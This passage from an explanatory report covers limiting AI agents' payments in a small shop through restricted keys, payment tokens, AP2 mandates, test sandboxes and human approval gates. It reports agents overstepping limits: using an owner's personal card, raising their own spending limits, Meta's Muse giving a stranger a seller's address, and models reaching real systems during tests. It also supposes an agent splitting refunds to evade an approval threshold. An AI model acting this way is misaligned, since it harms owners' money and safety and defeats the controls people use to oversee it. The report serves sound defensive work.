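If the owner sets up the key but forgets to check the rule, she may believe she has capped refunds at $40 when she has only restricted the agent to issuing refunds. She should test the rule by asking the agent for a $41 refund.

A $40 maximum also doesn't limit the number of refunds. Stripe lets an operator combine conditions in one rule, so the owner could require approval for any refund that is over $40 or comes after the fifth that day. The agent could then refund at most $200 a day without review.

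Leaving the other permissions at Read or None keeps the agent from giving money away in other ways. An agent that can't issue a large refund might add $60 of credit to the customer's balance instead. Stripe's default rules for agents don't cover balance credits, although the owner can add a rule for them. In this example she doesn't need to, because the agent has only read access to customers.

Stripe's approval rules can cover creating or cancelling a subscription, but its list of supported actions doesn't include changing one. If the owner wants the agent to pause subscriptions but never make them more expensive, her own software has to check each request, because neither the key nor an approval rule can allow one and block the other.

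Restricted credentials can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. A customer who lies about a broken mug can still get an $18 refund from an agent whose key grants only the permissions its job requires. Restricted credentials reduce the number of things that can go wrong, but the owner still needs a limit on the actions they allow.

### One key for each agent

Suppose the shop has a second agent for bookkeeping, which needs to read payouts and balances but never to issue a refund. If both agents use the same key, the key must permit everything either agent needs, and a forged invoice could lead the bookkeeping agent to refund a stranger. Stripe recommends a separate restricted key for each service, and the reasons apply equally to agents.

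Separate keys also make problems easier to trace and stop. Stripe keeps a request log for each key, so the owner can see which agent issued a refund. If the support agent misbehaves, she can cancel its key without stopping the bookkeeping.

Stripe (2026) lists expiry and scheduled replacement among the controls on restricted keys. An expiry date deals with the forgotten permissions that Mauriello warned about. If the shop adds an agent for the Christmas rush, its key can stop working on 2 January even if nobody remembers to revoke it. A forgotten expiry date can also stop useful work, so the owner needs a reminder before a key she still wants expires.

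To stop an agent at once, the owner can expire its key, which blocks requests from any software that uses it. She can also rotate the key, which replaces it with a new one. Stripe lets the old key keep working for up to seven days after a rotation so that the shop can switch over without an interruption. That overlap is dangerous if the key has been stolen. A thief who can issue $200 of refunds a day could cost the shop another $1,400 in seven days.

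Cancelling a key stops new requests but doesn't undo old ones. A subscription that the agent changed last week keeps its new price, and an advertising campaign that the agent started may well keep running. The owner therefore has to look for anything the agent left in progress, as she would when an employee leaves.

Stripe can also restrict a key to certain internet addresses, such as those of the shop's servers. If someone uses the key from another address, Stripe blocks the request and notifies the operator. This protects against a stolen key but not against a faulty agent, since the agent normally runs on the permitted servers.

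### Cards and tokens for a single purchase

A restricted key is less useful for buying inventory, because a small wholesaler is more likely to accept a card than to issue keys with separate permissions. An ordinary card is a broad credential, since an agent with the number can use it with almost any seller until the agent reaches the spending limit or someone cancels the card.

A *single-use virtual card*, such as the one from Stripe's Link wallet, is a card number that has no physical card and stops working after one payment. Any further attempt to pay with it fails, so an agent stuck in a retry loop can't charge the shop again on the same card. A single-use card also prevents an agent from reusing a saved number. The agent that paid with the owner's personal card could do so only because the shop's account at the wholesaler still held a working card number. If the shop had always paid with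 single-use cards, none of the saved numbers would have worked.

A *payment token* stands in for a card number and can carry its own conditions. For example, it might work only at one wholesaler, for at most $700, until Friday. A fraudulent seller who obtained this token couldn't use it to collect money, and the agent couldn't spend it at any other business.

The agent shouldn't be able to create its own tokens. Stripe's reference lists a single write permission for both issuing and revoking shared payment tokens. If the agent had that permission, it might issue another token when the first one ran out. The shop's software can keep the permission and give the agent only the token.

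Narrow payment credentials cause practical problems. Suppose the wholesaler quotes $640 for 200 mugs and then adds $28 for delivery. A token for exactly $640 fails, so the owner allows $700, and a seller who notices the higher limit might charge more. A wholesaler may also send 120 mugs now and 80 next week and charge for each delivery separately, in which case a single-use card would fail on the second charge.

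Cards and tokens of this kind also do little to restrict what the agent buys. With a $700 token for the wholesaler, it could buy 200 mugs or a pallet of unwanted teapots.

### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses a signed authorisation, called a *mandate*, that describes the permitted purchase. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 companies supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal.

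AP2 began with three mandates, for the customer's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two. A *checkout mandate* authorises the purchase of particular goods, and a *payment mandate* authorises the payment for them. Each can be *open*, stating conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or *closed*, referring to one specific purchase.

Suppose the owner will be away and wants the agent to buy 200 white mugs for no more than $700 by Friday. The purchase would work roughly like this:

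1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate with her conditions. A *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model may control, shows them to her, and she approves them.
2. Both mandates include a public key that belongs to the agent, which ties them to that agent. They should also have an expiry date. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task.
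3. The agent chooses the mugs, and the wholesaler returns a signed record of the order: 200 mugs at $3.20 each, or $640.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates. They contain a *hash* of the wholesaler's record, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the goods or the price, the code no longer matches.
5. The company that supplies the owner's payment details checks the payment mandate against her conditions and then gives the agent a payment credential. The agent passes this to the wholesaler with the checkout mandate.
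6. The wholesaler checks the order against her conditions, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order.

If the owner is present when the agent finds the mugs, she can skip the open mandates and approve the finished order directly.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so all the checks must run in ordinary code that gives the same result each time, even if the wholesaler also uses a language model to talk to customers. A persuasive message from the agent can't change the result of comparing $900 with a maximum of $700.

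UCP's *AP2 mandates*, which describes how AP2 fits into a related shopping standard, states that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. The wholesaler is responsible for checking that the goods match the owner's conditions, so a fraudulent one could skip that check. It would have more trouble getting around the payment check, because another company performs it.

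The owner also has to read the mandates before she signs them, because the agent drafts them and may have misunderstood her. It might write "$7,000" or leave out the colour of the mugs. Once she approves the draft, every later check will compare the order with the wrong conditions and report no problem.

An agent might also use one open mandate for several purchases. Two $640 orders would each satisfy a $700 maximum, but together they cost $1,280. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one, but this rule relies on compliance by the agent, which the protocol otherwise treats as untrusted. A cautious payment provider would keep its own record of which mandates an agent has used.

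Mandates also don't cover everything an agent does with money. AP2 starts with cards and similar payment methods and leaves bank transfers and digital currencies for later. Version 0.2 doesn't define how one agent could pass a mandate to another. Cancelling the hosting plan involves no checkout, so the owner would still have to keep the hosting account's login away from the agent.

### Who may raise the limit

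A spending limit does little good if the agent or person it applies to can raise it. In December 2025 the security company OX Security reported that one of its developers had accidentally used up its whole monthly budget for Cursor, an AI programming tool, within hours. When Cursor notified him that he had passed the limit, he found in his settings that he could raise the company's limit to more than $1 million. He wasn't an administrator, and the administrator received no notification.

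According to ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting*, Cursor's documentation said administrators could increase the spending limit. OX Security thought most customers would take this to mean that only administrators could. Cursor offered ways to restrict spending, but customers had to turn them on, and bills could appear hours or days after usage.

OX Security's researchers also built a demonstration attack in which a malicious link raised a team's limit and then ran up usage in the name of whoever clicked it. The $1 million was the limit that the developer could set. OX Security didn't claim that anyone had lost that much, though the accidental overspending was real.

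OX Security made a similar complaint about Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models, saying it had no built-in spending caps by default. Amazon replied that this wasn't a security problem because customers can set quotas and budgets and decide who may change the quotas. A large company with a security team may well configure those permissions correctly, but a small shop is likely to keep the provider's defaults. The default should therefore let only administrators change limits.

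An agent may raise a limit without an attacker's help. *I-HITL*, a study from Cornell Tech and Yale (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), found that nine of ten AI models raised their own spending limit in at least one run.

An agent with permission to spend must not also have permission to change its spending limits. In the mug shop, the agent may have a key for refunds and a card for stock, but only the owner should be able to change the refund rule, the card's limit or the advertising budget. If an advertising platform offers only one permission for both managing campaigns and setting budgets, the agent's requests should go through the shop's software, which should reject any that would change the budget.

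An agent could be allowed to lower its own spending limit but not raise it. If it suspected something was wrong, it could then reduce its limit or stop spending altogether. The shop might miss a sale as a result, but its largest possible loss would not increase.

Stripe supports this separation by allowing only administrators to create or edit approval rules by default. An operator can also require approval before anyone invites a new administrator, which closes an obvious way around that restriction. According to API Evangelist (2026), a site about software interfaces, programs have no public way to create an ordinary Stripe key, so a person has to create it in Stripe's web dashboard. This prevents an agent from using a narrow key to make itself a broader one, though API Evangelist treats the requirement as an obstacle to automation.

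These protections depend on Stripe distinguishing the agent from the owner. If the agent works in a browser where the owner is logged in as an administrator, Stripe will treat its requests as hers, and the agent can change every rule even if she has created a restricted key for it. The safest course is to keep the owner's login off any computer the agent can use.

A one-person shop has less protection than a larger business because Stripe's two-party approval requires someone other than the requester to approve an action. Stripe makes an exception for agents by counting a tagged key as a separate party, so the owner can review her agent's requests. But she has no second person to review her own changes to the rules, so it is even more important that the agent never acts under her name.

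### Why banks restrict agents

Many bank customers have given agents much broader access than a restricted key would allow. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that leading US banks found agents they hadn't approved inside customers' accounts, sometimes acting independently of the customers' instructions. The customers had typically given an AI assistant permission and their login details.

Meta's personal agent Muse connects to accounts through Plaid, a company that shares financial data between banks and other services. Customers may give Plaid their bank password or grant it access through the bank's own website. Mother Jones notes that this kind of access goes against most banks' guidelines, which generally require a human to log in.

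A senior bank official told Axios that banks have trouble telling one agent from another, and telling whether an agent is doing what the customer authorised or has gone rogue. A bank that can't tell agents apart can't give a customer's budgeting assistant more freedom than an agent that is emptying the account. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America have restricted agents' access, according to the Financial Times. Many banks allow certain AI tools only limited, read-only access, and others block agents.

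Read-only access removes the most direct danger, since an agent that can't make a transfer can't send one to the wrong person. It still allows much of what people want from these tools. Muse, for instance, helps users analyse their spending and plan ahead, which only requires reading the account. An agent with this access could warn the mug shop's owner on Thursday that Friday's payment to the wholesaler will overdraw her account. It couldn't move $300 from her savings to prevent the overdraft, so she may have to pay a fee if she misses the warning.

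Blocking is worse for customers. The owner would have to download her statements and give them to the agent herself, or go back to checking everything on Sundays. Customers who struggle to keep track of their money probably lose the most, because an assistant that does it for them would help them most. This doesn't show how large the loss is, and a bank that has to restore stolen money may reasonably put more weight on preventing theft.

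Supporters of restricted credentials would prefer a third option, in which the bank issues each agent its own credential. A customer might allow one agent to read every account and move up to $300 between her own accounts, but never to pay anyone else. The bank could then recognise the agent and cancel its access without locking the customer out. The bank still couldn't tell whether she wanted a particular transfer, but the money would stay in her own accounts.

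## The case for starting in test mode

An owner who doesn't know which permissions or limits her agent needs will choose them better after watching it work. A new agent will probably make most of its obvious mistakes in the first few days, and supporters of starting in test mode argue that those mistakes shouldn't cost her money.

In most businesses, a trainee can't practise ordering without placing real orders. Payment companies are an exception, because they have built copies of their services so that programmers can check their code before they charge anyone. In Stripe's *Advancing developer craft*, the keynote at which Bu and Rajpurkar showed their refund threshold, Bu said that Stripe's copies, called sandboxes, run on its actual infrastructure and respond as the real service does. A programming agent can create one without a Stripe account, according to Stripe's *Sandboxes*.

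### Keys, card numbers and clocks

Stripe's *Testing use cases* explains that a sandbox holds simulated customers, subscriptions, payments and refunds, and that card networks don't process any of its transactions. Only the API key sent with a request determines whether the request is test or live. An agent with a live key therefore issues real refunds, even if its owner has the sandbox open on her screen.

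Sandbox keys can be restricted too, so the agent can practise with the same permissions it will have later. The owner should create a new sandbox rather than use the older test mode that some accounts still have. That mode shares some settings with live mode, so an agent practising there could change how the real shop works.

Stripe's *Testing* lists fake card numbers that each produce a chosen outcome. Five of them would suit a new agent at the mug shop:

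| Card ending in | What happens | What the owner can watch for |
|---|---|---|
| 4242 | The payment succeeds | Whether the agent charges the right amount, once |
| 9995 | The card has insufficient funds | Whether the agent stops or keeps retrying |
| 0341 | The agent can save the card, but later charges fail | Whether it notices an unpaid subscription |
| 2685 | The payment succeeds, then the customer claims the goods never came | Whether it checks the delivery record before answering |
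| 5126 | A refund appears to succeed, then fails minutes later | Whether it goes back to the customer |

The best argument for test mode is probably that it lets the owner create rare failures on demand. A small shop might wait a year for a refund that appears to succeed and then fails, but in test mode the owner can produce ten of them in an afternoon.

Renewals would still take a month or a year to arrive, so Stripe lets an operator simulate time. She picks a starting date for a *test clock* and moves the clock forward by up to two billing periods at a time. The clock can't go backwards, so to repeat a test she has to start a new simulation.

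### One upgrade, from the request to the charge

Suppose a cafe pays $30 a month for a box of mugs and asks to switch to the $60 box partway through April. Using the steps in Stripe's *API and advanced usage*, the owner can rehearse the change like this:

1. She sets the clock to 1 April, creates a pretend cafe with the card ending in 4242, and starts the $30 subscription. Stripe creates a $30 invoice and marks it as paid.
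2. She moves the clock to 11 April, when 20 of the month's 30 days remain, and gives the agent an email in which the cafe asks for the bigger box.
3. The agent looks up the subscription and sends a request to replace the $30 price with the $60 price.
4. Stripe calculates a *proration*, an adjustment for the part of the month that remains, and holds it for the next invoice.
5. She moves the clock to 1 May, and Stripe drafts the invoice. She moves it forward another hour, and Stripe finalises the invoice and charges the card.

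The invoice adds up as follows:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for 20 unused days of the $30 box | $30 × 20/30 | −$20 |
| Charge for 20 days of the $60 box | $60 × 20/30 | $40 |
| The $60 box for May | | $60 |
| **Invoice on 1 May** | | **$80** |

If the agent told the cafe to expect a $60 bill, the owner learns of the mistake before a real customer opens an $80 invoice.

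In step 3, the agent can instead have Stripe invoice the extra $20 for April at once, which leaves $60 for May. Or it can turn proration off, in which case the customer pays only the full new price on the next invoice, according to Stripe's *Prorations*. The cafe would then pay $60 on 1 May, and the shop would not collect the $20 for April. Stripe accepts all three versions of the request without an error, so the owner has to read the invoice to know which one the agent chose.

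A test run may also expose duplicates. Stripe warns that new records can take a while to appear in search results. An agent that creates a subscription, searches for it, finds nothing and tries again will create a second one, and in live mode the cafe would pay for both.

### Test accounts, test networks and dry runs

Advertising platforms have offered something similar for years. When Facebook introduced its version, Owens wrote in *Developers Sandbox Mode* (2016) that new developers had avoided practising on real advertising accounts for fear of spending money by accident. The sandbox account accepts the same requests as a real one but shows no ads and charges nothing.

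Google's *Test accounts* explains that these accounts never show ads, so their figures for views, sales and cost stay empty and nobody can test billing in them. An agent can use one to practise setting up a campaign for Christmas mugs, but not to learn to notice when the mugs aren't selling.

Some advertising platforms now create real campaigns that start out paused. Meta's tool for developers and agents, described in *Introducing ads CLI* (2026), does this by default, and so does X's advertising connection for agents. The owner can then check the campaign's wording and budget before it costs anything. But the pause protects her only if the agent can't end it, and Meta's tool also lets an agent update campaigns, which presumably includes starting them.

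For tests that need real results, Google recommends a live account with a fixed, low daily budget. At $5 a day, two weeks of testing would cost about $70.

Digital currencies have *test networks*, separate copies of a blockchain on which the tokens are worthless. Test networks are good for catching a wrong address or a misplaced decimal point, but they can't show whether an agent values its tokens correctly, because test tokens have no market price.

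In a *dry run*, the agent works on the shop's real emails and orders, but the operator's software records each action the agent proposes instead of sending it to the provider. PayPal's shadow mode for budgets works on the same principle. Suppose the agent proposes 40 refunds of $18 each in one week, and the owner would have refused five. She learns that the agent is too generous and keeps the $90 those five would have cost her, but she has to answer all 40 customers herself.

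A dry run becomes less realistic with each step. If the agent proposes a refund on Monday and the software doesn't send it, the order still shows no refund on Tuesday, so the agent may propose it again. The owner can't tell whether a live agent would have paid twice. The software could return a fake success message, but then it would have to keep every later record consistent with it. Dry runs therefore suit single decisions, such as whether to grant a refund, better than long tasks.

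Providers also offer small dry runs. Stripe can preview the invoice for a plan change without making the change, so the agent could check the $80 before writing to a real cafe. Stripe prorates to the second, so the amount may shift slightly unless the software uses the same timestamp for the preview and the change.

Google Ads has a setting for validating a request without carrying it out, but the check is fairly shallow. When a developer complained that a request had passed the check and then failed on real campaigns, Google Ads API Forum Advisor (2021) replied in *CANNOT_SET_AD_ROTATION_MODE* that the check seemed to look only for missing parameters and incorrect values.

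| Form of test | Mistakes it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Payment sandbox | Wrong amounts, duplicates, badly handled declines | How real customers respond |
| Advertising test account | Wrong campaign settings | Cost, sales and billing |
| Paused campaign | Bad wording or a wrong budget in the actual campaign | Whether the ads sell anything |
| Test network | Wrong addresses and amounts | Whether the agent knows what a token is worth |
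| Dry run | Poor decisions about real customers | The provider's response and everything after it |

An operator with time for only two of these could start with the sandbox, to check that the agent can carry out a refund correctly, and then use a dry run to see whether it grants refunds to the right people.

### What test mode leaves out

Nobody in a sandbox wants anything. A real customer who hears that she can't have a free mug may write back four times, mention her sick child and threaten a bad review. The owner can write emails like that, or have another AI model play the customer, but a pretend customer gains nothing by finding the argument that works. Mistakes also provoke no complaints, since by default Stripe doesn't email customers from a sandbox. (Whether an agent behaves the same when it suspects a test is a separate dispute.)

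According to Stripe, a shop wins a sandbox dispute by submitting the text "winning_evidence" and loses by submitting "losing_evidence". This tests whether the shop's software records both results properly, but not whether the agent could write a reply that would convince a bank.

Late changes are also rarer in a sandbox than in real life. A live refund can appear to succeed and then fail, but in a sandbox this happens only with a specific test card, so an owner who doesn't know about that card will never see it. A test clock brings forward the renewals that the shop sells through Stripe, but not the bills that other companies send to the shop. If the agent commits the shop to a year of design software billed monthly, the payment company's sandbox won't produce the eleven invoices that follow the first.

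Test environments sometimes lack the spending controls that apply to real money. Circle's spending limits don't work on its test network, so an operator can watch an agent make a hundred correct transfers there without learning what it does when Circle rejects one for exceeding a limit. The agent might stop and report the problem, or it might split the payment into smaller ones, and the operator won't find out which until the wallet holds real money.

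She can find that out cheaply by putting a few dollars in a live wallet, setting the limit per transfer at 1 USDC, and asking the agent to send 2 USDC to another wallet she owns. If the limit fails, she still has the money, apart from any network fee. Afterwards she has to reset the limit before setting the one she wants, because Circle doesn't let a new limit overwrite an old one.

Stripe's approval rules work in a sandbox, which is where Rajpurkar gave her refund demonstration. After Stripe blocked the $250 refund, the agent read the error message and submitted a request for approval. That is the right response, and an owner would want to see it from her own agent before going live. Another agent might have tried to get around the rule by making three refunds of about $83, each under the $100 threshold. A sandbox's settings are separate from live ones, so even after a successful test, the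 owner has to check that the live account has the same rule.

### Keeping the test sealed

An agent must never have access to a test key and a live key at the same time. Suppose the owner asks an agent in a sandbox to refund order 412, which exists only in the live account. With the test key, the agent gets an error because Stripe can't find the payment. If the agent then finds a live key in a settings file, it may use that key and send a real customer $18 during a test. It would be treating the error as a credentials problem to fix, much like the agent that switched to the owner's personal card when its own failed.

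The opposite mistake, using the test key after the shop goes live, is harder to notice. The agent might report that it has invoiced a cafe $1,800 when the invoice exists only in the sandbox and the cafe will never receive it.

The live key belongs on a different computer from the test agent, or at least in storage the agent can't read. For advertising, Google recommends a separate test login with no access to any live account.

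To check that a test can't reach live accounts, the owner can start with the API key. Stripe's secret sandbox keys start with "sk_test_" and its restricted sandbox keys with "rk_test_", so her software can refuse to run a test with any other key. Google marks test accounts with a field that software can read, and returns an error if a project approved only for testing calls a live account.

She should then check that the agent can't reach live data by using its credentials to try to look up a real customer. The lookup should fail. A lookup is a better test than a refund because it does little harm if it works. Afterwards, she can check the live account for any activity by the agent during the test.

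A payment company's sandbox isolates only that company's service. If the agent can also use the shop's real mailbox, it can promise a real customer a refund even though its payments are simulated. Likewise, if its browser is still logged in to the wholesaler's website, any order it places there is real. The owner therefore has to check every tool the agent can use and either replace it with a test version or remove it. Specialists make this mistake too. According to Mint, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached real systems during security tests, and Anthropic has since begun confirming that its sandboxes are properly isolated.

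## The case for human approval of payments

Suppose the mug shop's agent has passed its tests and gone live, and it pays a $48 invoice from a packaging supplier for boxes that never came. The owner stopped ordering from that supplier in the spring, but the agent's card works there and the amount is under every limit. A spending limit allows any payment below it, whether or not the payment is correct. The owner would have refused this one if the agent had asked her first.

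Supporters of human approval argue that a person can judge whether a payment makes sense, often using knowledge that nobody thought to give the agent. The owner knows that mugs sell slowly in January, and that the wholesaler didn't mention a new bank account when they spoke on Tuesday. An approval gate lets her use that knowledge before the money leaves the account, which matters most for payments she can't reverse.

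### How a payment waits for approval

If the agent wants to buy 200 mugs for $640, the gate works like this:

1. The agent prepares the payment but can't send it.
2. The owner sees the payee, the amount, the purpose and the terms, such as the delivery date and whether the wholesaler accepts returns.
3. She approves or rejects the payment. If she doesn't answer, no money moves.
4. The provider carries out exactly the payment she approved. If the agent changes the order to 250 mugs, it has to ask again.

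The terms belong in the second step because a small first payment can hide a commitment, as it did with the design software.

The fourth step needs a way to hold the agent to her decision. When she approves a purchase in the Link wallet, Stripe releases a payment credential, which it can restrict by amount, currency and merchant. Meta's agent Muse also pays through Link. Stripe says that at businesses that don't accept Link, Muse gets a single-use card that covers only the approved purchase.

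The financial service Meow similarly lets AI assistants draft bank transfers, but the money moves only after a person approves the draft on Meow's dashboard. Meow's server enforces this rule for every assistant. If the agent's own app enforced it instead, a second agent connected to the same account could skip the approval step. The agent also must not have the owner's dashboard login, just as it must not be able to raise its own spending limit.

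### The agent's summary and the provider's record

An approval gate is weaker if the owner approves a summary that the agent wrote. Suppose the agent makes a unit error and drafts a payment of $6,400 for the mugs instead of $640. Its message to the owner still gives the price as $640, so she approves. The provider's record of the draft would have shown her $6,400.

Fraud causes the same problem. An agent that has accepted a forged invoice will probably describe it to the owner as genuine, and may repeat the fraudster's claim that the shop must pay today to avoid a late fee. The provider's record shows which account would receive the money, so the owner at least has a chance to notice that it isn't the wholesaler's.

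But the provider's record doesn't show why the shop is paying. To judge a refund for a broken mug, the owner also needs the customer's email and photograph, preferably the originals. A good approval screen would show the payee and amount from the provider's record next to the original invoice or complaint, and label any explanation written by the agent.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing every payment would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on the probability *p* that the action is wrong, the share *q* of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, the loss *L* that the shop can't recover, and the cost *c* of one review.

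Without a review, the average loss per action is p × L. With a review, the shop loses money only on the mistakes the reviewer misses, but it pays for the review every time, so the average cost is (1 − q) × p × L + c. The review is cheaper when

q × p × L > c.

Suppose 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, the owner catches 90% of those when she reviews them, and each review costs $1, which is two minutes of her time at $30 an hour. She should then review any action that could lose her more than $1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.01), or about $111.

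| What changes | Smallest payment worth reviewing |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the shop loses the full amount of a wrong payment | $111 |
| The shop recovers half the money from wrong payments | $222 |
| The agent improves and makes one mistake in 1,000 actions | $1,111 |
| The review takes ten minutes and costs $5 | $556 |
| The agent makes one mistake in eight actions | $9 |

The last row matches the dry run in which the owner would have refused five of 40 refunds. At that error rate, even an $18 refund is worth reviewing. As the agent improves, she can raise the threshold.

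The main reason to review refunds is that many customers won't return money they receive by mistake, so the owner should assume that she loses most of a wrong refund. Money spent on a wrong purchase may be hard to recover too. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks treat a purchase by an authorised agent as the customer's responsibility. His work gives him an interest in the problem, but his account fits the limits of ordinary card disputes.

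The loss can also be much larger than the payment. Cancelling the $10 hosting plan cost the shop $1,200 in sales. At the starting values, reviewing a cancellation like that saves $10.80 on average and costs $1, so the agent should ask before it cancels anything important.

Small payments can add up, as the refunds in the retry loop did, so the gate should also stop the agent when the total of its unreviewed payments for the day reaches the threshold.

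The formula leaves out the cost of good payments that the owner rejects by mistake. If she wrongly rejects one good payment in 100 and each mistake costs the shop $20 in profit, that adds about 20 cents to the cost of every review. Waiting for her approval also costs money. A request that she would review in two minutes at noon may cost a day's sales if it arrives while she is on a long flight.

### Habitual approval

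The main objection to approval gates is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when users have to approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention. In the formula, *q* falls while *c* stays nearly the same.

The best measurements come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure doesn't prove much alone, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

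A controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is more troubling. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Replacing the 90% catch rate with those rates, and keeping the other starting values, raises the owner's threshold from $111 to about $590 early in a session and $2,000 after 50 requests. Reviewing payments below those amounts would cost her more than it saves.

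A shop owner would probably catch more than 13.6% of wrong payments, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, and because "$6,400 to an unfamiliar account" is easier to understand than a line of code. But the experiment gives no reason to assume the owner would catch 90%, especially late in a long day.

Anthropic also published these results to support replacing most approval requests in its own product with auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a tired human reviewer to the automated check would have added little.

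Data from real sessions show the same pattern, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who choose auto mode may give the agent different work.

Many users turn approval requests off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips approval or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval turned off. If an owner sets up approval for every payment, it may therefore be off a month later.

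### Asking less often

Supporters of approval reply that these results count against frequent requests, and that an operator can ask less often. The simplest way is to require approval only for payments above a threshold. If the agent makes 60 payments a week and only four exceed a threshold of $111, the owner reviews four, and she is more likely to read the fourth request than she would be to read the sixtieth. Link lets its users either approve the amount of each purchase or approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent. With a budget, though, the owner doesn't see individual purchases in advance, so she again relies on a spending limit.

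She can also review small payments in batches. Suppose the agent wants to issue 30 refunds of $18 in one day, $540 in total, and 1% of them are wrong. Reviewing them one at a time would cost $30 and save less than $5. If the agent instead gives her a single list at 17:00 and she reads it in six minutes, the review costs $3 and pays for itself if she catches at least 56% of the mistakes. A list also makes it easier to notice that one customer appears on it four times. The drawback is that some customers wait most of a day for their money.

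A third possibility is for the user to approve a plan, which the agent then carries out without asking about every action. Anthropic introduced this for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, in November 2025, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic says the agent must still ask before it departs from the plan or does certain sensitive things, such as entering private information into a page. The agent can't make purchases under plan approval.

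People seem to read plans. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of the requests for individual actions. Some users probably reject a plan because they want a small change, so the gap doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. But it does show that they aren't approving plans out of habit.

For the mug shop, a plan might be to compare three wholesalers and order 200 white mugs by Friday for no more than $700. The owner can object to the whole idea, which she couldn't easily do if she saw only a request to pay one invoice. But she approves the plan before the agent has found a seller, so she can't yet check the seller's terms. If the final order is above her threshold, she should see the order too.

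### "Allow Always" on Facebook Marketplace

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he chose "Allow Always" for messages to buyers, but he expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit.

Without asking, Muse accepted a low offer for a keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's address. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, the buyer arrived at about 21:15 and received an automatic reply at 21:27 that read "Yep I'm here!" Robb knew nothing about it. The buyer left at 21:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

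Reports of the price differ. Mint says Muse accepted a $600 offer. But Robb's screenshots show the keyboard listed at CA$15, and Lautier reports in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur* that Muse went down to CA$10. The lower figures are more credible because they fit the screenshots and Robb's complaint about a lowball price.

David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb learned from the review that his permission covered a reply template containing his address, and he says Meta intends to make the permission request clearer. Meta's answer and Robb's complaint are compatible, because the software may have stayed within the permission he gave even though he didn't know how much it covered.

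A threshold based on price wouldn't have helped, because Muse gave away only CA$5. The more serious harm was that a stranger came to Robb's home at night. Approval rules therefore have to cover kinds of action as well as amounts.

Muse's rules distinguish between kinds of action, but they protect buyers better than sellers. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) states that purchases need approval every time, while users can give lasting permission for other tasks. A seller who accepts too little loses money, as does a buyer who pays too much. If the mug shop's owner gives her agent lasting permission to answer customers, she may also let it promise discounts and refunds. She could let it answer delivery questions without approval but require approval for any message that offers money or changes a price.

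Muse also suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another item, an error that Meta acknowledged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). After Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address, he asked friends to test it, and it gave the address to five more people, according to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*. An owner who regrets a lasting permission should therefore withdraw it in the settings instead of telling the agent to be more careful.

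### Approvals in Claude Duet

Anthropic released an early version of Claude Duet, an agent for professionals and small businesses, on 21 October 2026. It can buy supplies through Link or Shopify's Shop Pay, but the owner must approve each purchase, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. With Link, the owner approves the item and the amount, and Duet pays with a virtual card, so it never receives the owner's real card number.

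Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026) reports that Duet shows the owner what it is about to do, and waits for approval, before it sends a message, signs a document or deletes something, as it does before a purchase. Robb's keyboard sale would have paused for approval before the first message. But an agent that answers 40 customers a day would ask the owner 40 times, and such frequent requests lead people to approve without reading. Anthropic leaves Duet's other actions to the same automated check that it uses in Claude Code.

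The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* explains that Duet issues refunds through Stripe's MCP server, so Link's approval step for purchases doesn't cover them. Stripe marks refunds on that server as needing human confirmation. An owner can check that Duet asks for confirmation by having it refund a small test purchase of her own.

Duet won't trade securities or move money between financial accounts even if the owner approves, so the owner has to do these things herself. Anthropic evidently doesn't consider her approval enough protection for those actions.

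## The case for logging and later correction

Suppose the mug shop's agent invoices a cafe for $60 instead of $80 and orders twice as much packing tape as the shop needs this month. The owner can send a corrected invoice and use the extra tape in December. Supporters of logging and later correction argue that most business errors are similarly small and fixable. They would let the agent act and have the owner quickly find and fix its mistakes, because they believe preventing each mistake costs more than the mistakes do.

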